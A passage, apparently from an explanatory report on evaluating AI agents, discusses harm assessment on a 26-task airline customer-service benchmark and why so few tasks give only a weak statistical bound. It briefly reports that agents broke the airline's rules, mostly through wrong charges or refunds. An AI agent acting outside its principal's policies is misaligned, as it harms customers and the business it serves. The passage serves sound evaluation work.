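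They assess harm separately, because an average can hide rare disasters. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. But 26 tasks are too few to support strong conclusions. Even if the tasks were a random sample of real requests and an agent completed all of them, the assessor could be 95% confident only that λ was below 11%. Running each task five times would hardly improve that bound if most failures are systematic, as in the programming test.
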